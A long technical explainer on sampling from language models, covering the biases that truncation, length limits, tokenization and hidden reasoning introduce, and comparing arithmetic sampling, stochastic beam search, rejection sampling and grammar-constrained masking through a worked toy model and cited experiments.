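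Even mild truncation can affect many long texts. Amazon Web Services' reference page *Request and Response* lists a default top-p of 0.999 for Claude models that accept sampling settings. This removes at most 0.1% of the probability at each step, but over 500 tokens, up to 39% of untruncated texts could contain at least one token that the setting would have excluded. The default has no effect on the toy model because every next token there has a probability of at least 0.05.

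A length limit introduces no bias if the user keeps the unfinished texts and treats them as exact samples of the text up to that limit. Discarding them can bias the estimate. Suppose that 10% of replies run past the limit and half of those contain an error, compared with 5% of the shorter replies. The true error rate is 9.5%, but an estimate from the finished replies alone would be 5%. More draws won't fix this, because the long replies, which contain errors more often, would still be discarded.

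Companies can also add instructions that the user never sees. The draws are then exact samples from the model's distribution for a different prompt from the one the user wrote. If the hidden text changes between draws, for example because it includes the date, the draws come from different distributions.

Safety filters can also affect which model a sample comes from. Anthropic runs classifiers that can decline a request to Claude Fable 5.2, and a developer can set declined requests to retry automatically on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. A tester who turns this option on could end up with outputs from two models in one sample.

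### What commercial interfaces allow

Someone who runs a downloaded model can meet all of these conditions, but should check that the software hasn't loaded the developer's recommended settings. Users of the most capable commercial models have very little control.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. Developers can use these options with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by turning reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning. Even where token probabilities are available, developers have to request them, according to OpenAI's reference pages.

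Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, and the model's reasoning is always on. Developers also can't write the beginning of the reply, so they can't measure how the model would continue from a chosen opening. For the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, any temperature or top-p other than the default produces an error, according to LiteLLM, which makes software that connects programs to many companies' models. OpenRouter instead ignores the settings for Claude 5 Sonnet without producing an error, so a researcher could compare "temperature 0.5" with "temperature 1" and not realize that both sets of samples come from the same distribution.

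A fixed temperature doesn't rule out unbiased sampling if it is fixed at 1, the value an unbiased sampler needs. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message from GPT-5 nano, according to which the model supports only the default temperature of 1. OpenAI could still apply truncation or a hidden prompt.

If an interface reports token probabilities, a user can test its sampling by drawing the first token a thousand times and comparing the observed shares with the reported probabilities. For a token with a probability of 0.6, the share should usually be within 0.03 of that. The test can detect an undeclared temperature or heavy truncation, as long as the company reports the probabilities from before those changes. It can't detect a hidden prompt, which would change the probabilities and the draws in the same way.

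### One text, many token sequences

A model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, but people read strings of characters, and several token sequences can spell the same string. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, in which the word "cab" can be one token (cab), two (ca + b or c + ab) or three (c + a + b). Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 allows more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split the paper's abstract into tokens.

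The probability of a string s is the sum over all of them:

$$P(s) = \sum_{t\,:\,t \text{ spells } s} p(t).$$

When developers prepare training data, the tokenizer splits each string into tokens in one fixed way, called the canonical tokenization. Models can still produce other tokenizations of the same string, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability at every step.

None of this affects ancestral sampling. The program draws a token sequence with its exact probability and then joins the tokens into a string, so each string appears with its full probability, summed over its tokenizations. Calculating the probability of a given string is harder. The usual shortcut is to run the model on the canonical tokenization alone, which gives a lower bound. Geh and colleagues prove that calculating the full sum is #P-hard, as calculating Z can be for a constraint.

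Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that researchers should estimate the sum anyway. Chirkova and colleagues then measured the error from the shortcut in GPT-2 and BLOOM by sampling 30 tokenizations for each passage of about 800 tokens. In most cases, estimating the sum improved bits per character, a logarithmic measure, by less than 0.5% over the canonical figure. The largest gap was 2%, for GPT-2 on transcripts of White House speeches, and gaps tended to be larger for text with long, rare words.

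A small percentage gap in log probability can be a large factor in the probability itself. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, the 0.45% gap was 0.005 bits per character. Over 1,000 characters that adds up to 5 bits, so the passage's true probability is 2⁵ = 32 times the canonical figure. The canonical figure is fine for comparing how well two models predict ordinary English, but it may be far off as the probability of one long text.

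For short strings, the canonical tokenization is usually enough to estimate the probability. Geh and colleagues estimated the sum over all tokenizations for questions from a science quiz and never found it meaningfully higher than the canonical probability. They found exceptions among rare words. For "tongueless", the canonical split in Google's Gemma model has three tokens and 47% of the word's total probability, while the split into "tongue" and "less" has 52%. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical split has 0.04% of the total, and one other split has 99.5%.

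Models generate non-canonical token sequences surprisingly often. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a model's fit to real text improves if one rules out non-canonical sequences and rescales the remaining probabilities. The improvement in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the model's probability that falls on canonical sequences. It was 1.4 bits per text for Llama 3.1 8B, which implies a canonical share of about 38%, and 1.9 bits for the smallest GPT-2, which implies about 27%.

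The two measurements concern different texts, so these shares need not contradict the results for quiz questions. A text is non-canonical if it contains even one non-canonical split, so the share of canonical texts falls with length. Geh and colleagues also found that most of the non-canonical sequences the models wrote were code or text in languages other than English.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, observed the effect in everyday tasks. They asked models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short Wikipedia texts, repeating each request 100 times. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, produced the same German sentence about a Brazilian river once as 26 tokens and once as 28. A customer who pays by the token would pay 7.7% more for the longer version. Across these tasks and a set of mathematics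 problems, 5% to 29% of the German outputs from Qwen and a Llama model were non-canonical.

A researcher who counts different token sequences as different outputs will therefore overstate a model's variety. Comparing strings avoids this. Outsiders have to compare strings for the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models that Chatzi and colleagues tested, because the interfaces return the string and the number of tokens but not the tokens themselves.

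Chatzi et al. and Vieira et al. both propose restricting models to canonical sequences. This may bring a model closer to its training data, but it changes the distribution of strings, so it is unsuitable for studying the model as it is.

### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write a long intermediate text before the answer, and companies often hide some or all of it. Many different reasoning texts r can lead to the same answer y, so the answer's probability is again a sum:

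$$P(y) = \sum_r p(r)\, p(y \mid r).$$

Sampling also handles this sum automatically. If the program draws the reasoning and then the answer, and discards the reasoning, the answer is an exact sample. But the answer's token probabilities give only p(y | r), its probability given the one reasoning text r that the model sampled.

The toy model illustrates this if its first token stands for hidden reasoning and its second token is the answer. The answer w has a total probability of 0.56, but a user who saw its token probability would read 0.40 after A or 0.80 after B. The effect may be stronger in reasoning models. Once the reasoning has reached a number, the model may write that number with a probability close to 1, even if a second attempt would have reached a different one.

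Averaging p(y | r) over many independent reasoning texts gives an unbiased estimate of P(y), usually with much lower variance than counting answers. For the answer z, each draw contributes 0.05 after A or 0.20 after B, with a variance of 0.0054. Counting contributes 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.0979, so it needs about 18 times as many draws for the same precision. Averaging requires the probability of a chosen answer after each reasoning text, which is easy to get from a downloaded model. The GPT-6 models don't report token probabilities when they reason, so their users have to count answers.

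Reasoning also makes length limits a bigger problem. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning counts towards the maximum length of a reply, and Anthropic warns that a request with a low limit can stop before the model has written any answer. The completed answers then come disproportionately from short reasoning, so if the model solves a question sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly, both the sampled answers and the measured accuracy will be biased.

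### Rounding errors

Even with every setting correct, the same model can give slightly different probabilities for the same text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models usually run at much lower precision, and the software may change the order of additions depending on how many texts it processes together, so the batch size can very slightly affect a draw.

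For estimating frequencies, these differences are normally tiny compared with the sample's random error, but they matter more for reproducing a particular text. If rounding changes the selected token in one step out of 10,000, two runs with identical random numbers will diverge within a 1,000-token text about 10% of the time. After that, the texts may have nothing in common. A researcher who wants others to check the results should save the texts themselves, since the seed may not be enough to recreate them.

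## Arithmetic sampling and sampling without repeats

More than half of ten independent draws from the toy model are repeats. Arithmetic sampling, the method of Vilnis and colleagues, reduces repeats by spreading the draws evenly over the model's distribution. Stochastic beam search never repeats a draw, but its draws must be weighted to give unbiased estimates.

### One random point per text

Ancestral sampling uses a new random number for every token, while arithmetic sampling uses one for the whole text. Arithmetic sampling divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one per text, each with a length equal to the text's probability. In the toy model, the interval for Aw runs from 0 to 0.24, the next one, for Ax, ends at 0.42, Ay's at 0.57, Az's at 0.60, Bw's at 0.92 and Bz's at 1.

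A real model can produce far too many texts to list, but the program can find the text at 0.80 without listing them. It starts with the first-token probabilities, where B covers the stretch from 0.6 to 1. The point 0.80 is halfway along that stretch, since (0.80 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.5. The program then uses 0.5 as the point for the second token. After B, w covers the stretch from 0 to 0.8, which contains 0.5, so the text is Bw. This takes no more calls to the model than ordinary sampling. A random point lands in a text's interval with a probability equal to the interval's length, so the result is an exact sample.

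To draw N texts, the program spaces N points 1/N apart and shifts them all by the same random amount, wrapping around at 1. With N = 4 and a shift of 0.05, the points are 0.05, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80, which give Aw, Ax, Ay and Bw. Four evenly spaced points give four different texts 72% of the time, compared with 17% for four independent draws. Once the program has chosen the shift, separate machines can decode the points without communicating.

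An average of exact samples is unbiased even when the samples depend on each other, as they do here. Each text is an exact sample because the uniformly random shift makes the position of each point, taken alone, uniformly random too.

Each text is an exact sample from the model only if the points have unlimited digits. The code that Google Research (2024) released for the method stores the points as single-precision numbers, which hold about 24 binary digits. A token of probability 1/2 uses up one of these digits, and a token of probability 1/4 uses up two. Once a text's probability falls below about 1 in 17 million, which may take only a sentence, the original digits are gone and rounding errors influence the remaining tokens. A program can avoid this by adding fresh random digits to each point as the text grows.

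### How much even spacing helps

Bw's interval is 0.32 long, so four points spaced 0.25 apart always hit it, while four independent draws include Bw with probability 0.786. The improvement for Bz is much smaller, with the probability of including it rising from 0.284 to 0.32.

If a text's probability p is at most 1/N, no two points can land in its interval. The expected number of hits is Np, and since there is never more than one hit, Np is also the probability of a hit. For independent draws the probability is

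$$1-(1-p)^N = Np - \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,p^2 + \dots,$$

which is almost the same when Np is small. With 100 draws and p = 0.00001, even spacing raises the chance of seeing the text from 0.09995% to 0.1%.

*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that no sampler can do better than this if each draw follows the model's own distribution. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N draws succeeds is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is Np, or 1 if Np is larger. Even spacing has the greatest advantage over independent draws when N is about 1/p, where it makes at least one success certain, compared with a chance of about 63% for independent draws.

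Even spacing therefore helps find a rare text only when the sample is large enough to have a good chance of finding it with independent draws. A 95% chance of finding a text with probability p takes 0.95/p evenly spaced points, compared with about 3/p independent draws. For Az, that is 32 points instead of 99 draws, but a text with a probability of 0.00001 still takes 95,000 points.

These results hold for a single text, or for all texts with the same opening, because either one fills a single unbroken interval. When an event is spread over several intervals, arithmetic sampling can do worse than independent draws. The texts ending in z occupy the intervals from 0.57 to 0.60 and from 0.92 to 1, which are about a third apart, so three evenly spaced points sometimes land in both. The chance of at least one hit is 0.29, slightly below the 0.295 for three independent draws, and the estimated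 share of texts ending in z has a slightly higher variance (0.0335 against 0.0326).

The strongest guarantees cover quantities that nobody needs to estimate by sampling, because the model's token probabilities already give the exact probability of a known text or opening. These guarantees are still useful for finding texts that nobody thought to look for.

### A gap in the published definition

Vilnis and colleagues space the points slightly differently, placing them at i/(N + 1) for i from 1 to N, plus the shared shift. This leaves one of the N + 1 equally spaced positions empty, so one gap is twice as wide as the others. With this spacing, a text with a probability above 1/(N + 1) can be missed, although they state that it must appear at least once.

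With N = 4 and a shift of 0.795, the points are 0.995, 0.195, 0.395 and 0.595, which give Bz, Aw, Ax and Az. Bw is missing, although its probability of 0.32 is well above 1/5, because its interval lies inside the gap between 0.595 and 0.995, which is twice as wide as the others. Bw is missed for 8% of shifts. With this spacing, a text is certain to appear only if its probability is at least 2/(N + 1).

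The Google Research code has the same double gap. The gap doesn't bias averages, because each point is still uniformly random, and it shrinks as N grows. Spacing the points 1/N apart, as Li and colleagues and Sato (2026) do, removes the double gap. Sato's *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* proves that, with this spacing, a text of probability p is certain to appear once N reaches 1/p.

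### Experiments on translation and reasoning

Vilnis and colleagues tested the method on T5-base, a small Google model that they trained further to translate English into French. For each sentence they generated a set of translations and recorded the BLEU score of the best one.

| Translations per set | Beam search | Arithmetic sampling | Ancestral sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.15 | 43.20 | 42.74 |
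| 10 | 47.0 | 46.62 | 45.90 |
| 20 | 49.94 | 49.39 | 48.68 |

Arithmetic sampling closed between a third and two thirds of the gap between ancestral sampling and beam search. Its translations scored about the same on average as those from ancestral sampling, as they should for an unbiased method, so the improvement came from greater variety.

The comparison with beam search is less clear. The samplers ran at eight temperatures from 0.1 to 0.8, so they drew from sharpened versions of the output distribution. Judging by the paper's description, the researchers also seem to have taken the best translation over all eight temperatures for each sentence, which would have given the samplers eight times as many candidates as beam search. Both samplers had the same advantage, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

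Arithmetic sampling also made estimates more precise. For each of 100 sentences, the researchers estimated the average BLEU score of the model's translations 100 times. With about 16 draws per estimate, the standard deviation was half that of ancestral sampling. Halving it with independent draws would take four times as many, so 16 evenly spaced points gave about the same precision as 64 independent draws. The advantage was most noticeable at low temperatures, where a few translations hold most of the probability.

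*Quasi-Random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* (Amballa, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) applied arithmetic sampling to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. The models wrote 40 solutions to each problem, and the most common answer became the final answer. Compared with ancestral sampling, accuracy rose by 4.75 percentage points for Gemma-7B and 3.25 for Llama-2-7B. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.05 points.

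Arithmetic sampling doesn't make a single solution more likely to be correct, so any gain must come from steadier votes. With 40 votes, sampling noise should change the winner only when two answers are nearly tied, so a gain of almost five points is surprising and may be partly chance.

The same researchers also used both samplers for minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the translation most similar to the others in a set. With five translations per set, arithmetic sampling scored 0.45% to 0.89% higher than ancestral sampling on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. However, they picked each ancestral set from a larger pool with replacement. If the pool held 40 translations, about 23% of the sets contained the same draw twice, which would put ancestral sampling at a small disadvantage.

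Li and colleagues tested newer models, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, on number puzzles, mazes, sudoku and a pattern-completion task. Arithmetic sampling reached the same pass@k as independent sampling with 25% to 47% fewer draws, and came close to the theoretical ceiling. The conditions suited the method. Answers were short, at most 32 tokens for the number puzzles and mazes and 280 for the other tasks, and each solution could be written in only a few ways. For every task except pattern completion, they had also trained the model on 50,000 solved examples. They used a top-p of 0.95, so the draws were exact samples from the truncated distribution rather than the full output distribution.

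The usual formula for pass@k, which averages over all groups of k draws, doesn't work for evenly spaced points. Suppose Bw is the only correct answer in the toy model. The probability of at least one success is 0.538 for two independent draws and 0.64 for two evenly spaced ones. Applied to four evenly spaced points, the usual formula gives 0.593 on average, which matches neither probability. Li and colleagues instead take every second point, since positions 1 and 3, or 2 and 4, form an evenly spaced pair. The result depends on the sampler as well as the model, so it isn't comparable with a pass@k measured in the usual way.

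Dependence between samples can also affect training. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, and it learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Arithmetic sampling made such groups rarer, and Li and colleagues reached the same accuracy in half as many training steps. But the comparison assumes that the attempts are independent, and with arithmetic sampling they are not, so the training signal is slightly biased. Li and colleagues suspect that this bias is why a looser scheme, with one random point in each of N equal slices, worked better for training even though it covers the distribution less evenly.

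### Token order and shared openings

In arithmetic sampling, the order in which the program lays out the tokens affects which texts tend to appear together, but doesn't change any text's probability. If the program listed z before w after B, Bz would cover the stretch from 0.60 to 0.68, next to Az. Three evenly spaced points would then include a text ending in z with probability 0.33, the highest possible, instead of 0.29.

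The order of a model's vocabulary usually has little to do with meaning. In Sato's example, a small model was asked to name a day when most people call home. The tokens "Christmas" and "christmas" lie far apart in the vocabulary, so three evenly spaced points produced both, plus "Halloween". Sato reorders the vocabulary so that tokens with similar internal representations are neighbours. With the new order, the answers began with "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother". The reordering takes a few minutes per model, and using the new order adds about two millionths of a second per token to sampling.

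Sato then measured how many common human answers the models covered with three attempts at each question. For four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, arithmetic sampling covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more than independent sampling. The new order added at most another 0.33 points, a gain that exceeded the margin of error for only two models. Most of the benefit therefore came from even spacing. Google Research's code takes the simpler approach of shuffling the vocabulary at every step.

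Even spacing mostly affects how texts begin. Points that share an opening stay evenly spaced within it, but once each point has its own opening, the spacing no longer helps to make the rest of the texts differ. With 16 points, this happens when the openings have probabilities below 1/16, often within the first few words. If a model can start a reply with "Sure", "Certainly" or "Of course", the spacing may do little more than vary that phrase. In a long solution to a mathematics problem, the first words probably have little bearing on the final answer, which is another reason for caution about the GSM8K gains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that long reasoning would need a way to spread draws over different solutions, not just different wordings.

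### Stochastic beam search

Arithmetic sampling can still repeat a text, as it does with Bw for 28% of shifts when N = 4. Someone who needs four different texts can draw independently and ignore repeats, which takes seven draws on average in the toy model. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) gives a method for sampling k different texts without replacement in one pass. The first text has its usual probability, and each later one comes from the remaining texts, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

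The method extends the Gumbel-max trick, in which each option gets a random arrival time, with a rate equal to its probability, and the earliest option wins. Taking the first k arrivals gives a sample without replacement. Applying this directly to whole texts would require a random time for every possible text. But the earliest arrival among all texts with a given opening is a random time of the same kind, with a rate equal to the opening's probability, so the program can draw a time for an opening before computing any of its continuations. Kool and colleagues use scores instead of times. Each score is the log-probability plus Gumbel noise, and the highest score corresponds to the earliest time.

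Suppose the toy model's earliest arrival is at time 0.9 and the program wants three texts. It draws provisional times for the first tokens, say 1.5 for A and 0.7 for B, and shifts both by the same amount so that the earlier one matches 0.9. A is now at 1.7 and B at 0.9. It does the same within each opening:

| Text | Provisional time | Time after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Aw | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Ax | 2.2 | 1.7 |
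| Ay | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Az | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| Bw | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Bz | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The three earliest are Bz, Ax and Bw. An ordinary beam search of width 3 would always return Bw, Aw and Ax.

With longer texts, the program keeps only the k openings with the earliest times at each step. This never loses a text that belongs in the sample. A text's time is never earlier than its opening's, so if k other openings have earlier times, each of them leads to at least one text that is earlier than any text from the dropped opening. Drawing fresh noise at every step would not work, because an improbable opening would need a lucky draw at every step to be kept.

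The chance that each text appears among four draws depends on the method:

| Text | Independent draws | Evenly spaced points | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aw | 0.666 | 0.960 | 0.870 |
| Ax | 0.548 | 0.720 | 0.794 |
| Ay | 0.478 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Az | 0.115 | 0.120 | 0.199 |
| Bw | 0.786 | 1 | 0.924 |
| Bz | 0.284 | 0.320 | 0.478 |

Sampling without replacement finds Bz with a probability above the ceiling of Np = 0.32 because its later draws no longer follow the model's probabilities. This makes rare texts too common in the sample. If the four texts counted equally, the average share ending in z would be 0.169 instead of 0.11.

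Kool and colleagues correct this by weighting each text according to its chance of inclusion. The program gives up the last text in the sample and uses its arrival time τ as a threshold. A text of probability p arrives before τ with probability 1 − e^(−pτ), so its weight is

$$w = \frac{p}{1-e^{-p\tau}}.$$

In the example, Bw arrives last, at τ = 2.4. Bz gets a weight of 0.458 and Ax a weight of 0.513, so the estimated share of texts ending in z is 0.458. This is far from the true share of 0.11, but the average over many runs is exactly right. Dividing by the total weight, 0.971, gives 0.472. This normalised estimate is biased but consistent, and it varied much less from run to run in the paper's experiments.

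Those experiments estimated average BLEU scores and the spread of a translation model's distribution for three English sentences, repeating each estimate 100 times with up to 250 texts. At temperatures below 0.5, the normalised estimates varied less than those from independent draws and showed no visible bias. At 0.5, the two methods were about equal. Higher temperatures spread the probability over more texts, so independent draws seldom repeat and preventing repeats has little benefit. The same would apply to long replies from a chat model at a temperature of 1, where almost every draw is different.

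On 3,003 sentences, stochastic beam search produced more varied sets of translations than diverse beam search, a method that penalises similarity, at the same average quality. At low temperatures, its best translation was about as good as the best from ordinary beam search.

Generating k texts this way takes about as many model evaluations as k independent draws, but the program must compare all the unfinished texts after every token. Vilnis and colleagues explain that this comparison is prohibitively slow over an ordinary network, so a large beam needs many chips joined by very fast connections. Arithmetic sampling can instead run on any number of separate small machines, each with its own copy of the model.

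Other ways to avoid repeats also have drawbacks. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) describes UniqueRandomizer, which draws texts one at a time and records earlier draws to rescale the remaining probabilities. It needs no comparison after each token, but each draw must finish before the next can start. Conditional Poisson stochastic beam search, which *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) covers, still works step by step like beam search, but it replaces the choice of the top k with a different random selection to reduce overlap between texts and bias in estimates.

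## Rejection sampling, and why masking forbidden tokens distorts the distribution

Ancestral and arithmetic sampling draw from everything a model can write, but users often want only texts that satisfy a constraint. Rejection sampling draws texts as usual and discards those that break it. This method is exact, but very slow if few texts pass. Most software therefore blocks forbidden tokens during generation, which is fast but gives the permitted texts the wrong probabilities.

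### Draw, test, discard

The program draws a complete text by ancestral sampling and returns it if the text satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, the program discards the text and starts again with fresh random numbers.

The proof that this is exact is short. Z is the probability that a single draw satisfies the constraint. For the program to return a permitted text x, some number k of draws must fail, and the next draw must be x:

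$$P(\text{returned text} = x) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-Z)^k\, p(x) = \frac{p(x)}{Z}.$$

This is the target probability. For Bz in the toy model, under the constraint "ends in z", it is 0.727.

Each draw succeeds with probability Z, so the program needs 1/Z draws on average. In the toy model, where Z is 0.11, that is 9.1 draws. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found an acceptance rate of about 0.004 for SQLite test files, so one valid file would take around 250 draws.

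A limit on the number of attempts doesn't bias the texts that the program returns, because a permitted text's share of the successes is the same at every attempt. A time limit, like a length limit, can introduce bias by excluding long texts.

Rejection sampling needs only a yes-or-no test of finished texts, not token probabilities, so it also works through a commercial interface, as long as the interface samples from the unaltered output distribution. If the program can detect that a partial text will fail however it continues, it can abandon the text at that point, which saves tokens and leaves the result exact.

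### What token masking does to the probabilities

Token masking avoids discarding anything. At each step, a checker finds the tokens that can still lead to a permitted text. The program sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws the next token. Research papers call this locally constrained or grammar-constrained decoding. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) names XGrammar and Outlines as widely used programs that work this way.

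In the toy model, both A and B can lead to a text ending in z, so the checker blocks neither, and the program draws A with its usual probability of 0.6. The checker then blocks every token except z, so the program produces Az with probability 0.6 and Bz with probability 0.4. The correct probabilities are 0.273 and 0.727, so masking has reversed which text is more likely. The model seldom writes z after A, but masking forces it to, without correcting for how unlikely z was.

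Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give a more extreme example. A model writes five binary digits, and all 32 strings are equally likely. The grammar permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the remaining digits must then also be 0. The string 00000 therefore gets a probability of 1/2, and the other 16 get 1/32 each.

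This example is adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested the same grammar on Mixtral-8x7B. When the model was asked for a binary string ending in 1, about 90% of its strings did so without masking, but only 30% did with masking, because so many were 00000. The grammar allowed strings ending in 1, so the masking itself made the model less likely to follow the instruction.

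Nie and colleagues measured the distortion by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the toy model it is 0.6 − 0.273 = 0.327. For Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 with sets of 3 to 24 permitted JSON strings. For strings of balanced brackets it reached 0.996, so masking produced almost none of the texts it should have.

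The bracket result is an extreme case, since Qwen3-8B had only about a 1 in 10 million chance of writing a valid string unaided. The target distribution therefore describes the model's behaviour in a situation that almost never arises, and users may not want it. With a toy model on the same grammar, valid strings averaged 2.8 in length under the target and 5.9 under masking. Short strings are more likely under the target because every extra bracket is another chance to break the rules. Someone who wants varied test inputs might prefer the longer strings that masking produces.

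The total variation distance between the masked distribution and the target is at most 1 − Z. Masking divides the probabilities of permitted tokens by numbers no greater than 1, so it never lowers a permitted text's probability below p(x). The target probability is p(x)/Z, so masking can understate it by at most p(x)/Z − p(x), which sums to 1 − Z over all permitted texts. If a model satisfies a constraint 95% of the time unaided, masking can change the probability of any set of texts by at most 5 percentage points. Rejection sampling would then need only about 1.05 draws per text on average, so when Z is close to 1, exact sampling takes little extra compute.

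### The lookahead probability

A program can sample from the target token by token if it takes into account what is likely to happen after each token. The lookahead probability h of an unfinished text is the probability that the model, continuing it without any constraint, will end up with a permitted text. By Bayes' rule, the next-token probability under the target is

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, C) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; h(x_{\le t})}{h(x_{<t})},$$

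where x with the subscript <t stands for the tokens before step t. The program multiplies each next-token probability by the lookahead probability of the text that results, then rescales.

In the toy model, h is 0.05 after A and 0.20 after B. The weights for the first token are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for A and 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 for B, which rescale to the correct probabilities, 0.273 and 0.727. In the binary-digit example, h is 1/16 after 0 and 1 after 1, so the first digit is 0 with probability 1/17.

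When the token probabilities are multiplied over a whole text, every lookahead probability except the first and last appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so it cancels. The last is 1 for a permitted text, and the first, that of the empty text, is Z, so the product is p(x)/Z.

Masking uses the same formula but treats every lookahead probability above zero as 1. It is therefore exact only if all permitted tokens at each step have the same lookahead probability, as Nie and colleagues prove. This condition holds for the constraint "begins with B", because any continuation is allowed after B. It often fails for grammars with nested brackets or a few rigid templates.

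Calculating h exactly is as hard as calculating Z. Nie and colleagues show that it is #P-hard for general grammars, even if the language model is trivial. For small grammars, a program can work backwards from the finished texts and store every value of h. Otherwise it has to estimate h, most directly by letting the model continue each candidate token several times and counting how many continuations satisfy the constraint. On the bracket grammar with the toy model, eight continuations per candidate reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.018, but took 86 model evaluations for every token written.

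An estimate that needs less computation, looking just one token further ahead, only reduced the distance to 0.359. On one JSON format, it raised the distance from 0.575 to 0.622. A small absolute error in h can also distort the distribution badly when h is small. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, and the permitted tokens have an average lookahead probability of h̄, the total variation distance at that step is at most δ/(h̄ − δ). An error of 0.01 matters little when h̄ is 0.5, but when h̄ is 0.02 the bound is 1, the largest possible total variation distance.

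### Rejection from a different proposal

Another way to correct masked texts is to reject some of them. Rejection sampling doesn't have to draw from the model itself. It can draw from any proposal q that is able to produce every permitted text. Write s(x) for the target before rescaling, which under a constraint is p(x) for permitted texts and 0 for the rest. The method needs a number M such that s(x) ≤ M q(x) for every text. It draws x from q and accepts it with probability

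$$\frac{s(x)}{M\,q(x)}.$$

The chance of drawing x and accepting it is s(x)/M, which is proportional to the target, so the accepted texts are exact samples from it. The acceptance rate is Z/M. Ordinary rejection sampling is the case where q is the model and M is 1.

Suppose the proposal is the toy model with masking, which writes Az with probability 0.6 and Bz with probability 0.4. The ratio s(x)/q(x) is 0.03/0.6 = 0.05 for Az and 0.08/0.4 = 0.20 for Bz, so M can be 0.20. The program accepts every Bz and a quarter of the Az texts. Its acceptance rate is therefore 0.55, and it needs 1.8 draws per accepted text on average instead of 9.1.

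M is hard to find because it must bound the ratio for every possible text, and the ratio is a product over all the tokens of a text, with no simple formula for its largest value. With masking, M = 1 is always safe, but the acceptance rate is then Z, the same as in ordinary rejection sampling, so masking gives no improvement. With other proposals, there may be no valid M. For example, if the target gives each token a probability 10% higher than the proposal does, the ratio is about 14,000 after 100 tokens and keeps growing.

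Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, propose going ahead without a valid bound. Their quasi-rejection sampling uses a number β of the user's choice in place of M, and accepts a text with certainty whenever s(x) is greater than β q(x). The accepted texts then follow a distribution proportional to the smaller of s(x) and β q(x), so texts above the limit come up too rarely. In the toy model with masking as the proposal, this gives:

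| β | Acceptance rate | Probability of Az | Probability of Bz | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.327 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.156 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.273 | 0.727 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.273 | 0.727 | 0 |

Raising β improves the samples until it reaches the true bound. Raising it further only wastes draws. Below the true bound the method is approximate, but the user can estimate how far off it is. Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at most the total target probability of the texts above the limit. They also estimate the distance by reweighting draws from the proposal. However, if the proposal almost never produces some texts that are important under the target, those texts will be missing from both the sample and the error estimate.

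One of their experiments required GPT-2 to mention "Wikileaks", which it did unaided in about 1 of 10,000 texts. A version of the model trained to approximate the target gave very low error at an acceptance rate higher than 1 in 10,000. In another experiment, a GPT-2 model that wrote biographies had to write only about scientists, half of them women, while staying as close as possible to its usual distribution. The model alone wrote about scientists in 1.8% of texts and about women in 7.5%. A proposal trained for the task reached 69.0% and 27.3%. Quasi-rejection sampling raised these to 99.7% and 44.8% at an acceptance rate of 1 in 10, and to 99.8% and 49.5% at 1 in 1,000. Most of the improvement therefore came at 1 in 10, and the last few percentage points took a hundred times as many draws.

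### Remembering dead ends

Each text that a program draws also gives it information about the lookahead probabilities. After writing Az, the program can record that z has a probability of only 0.05 after A and that every other token there is forbidden, then use this in later draws.

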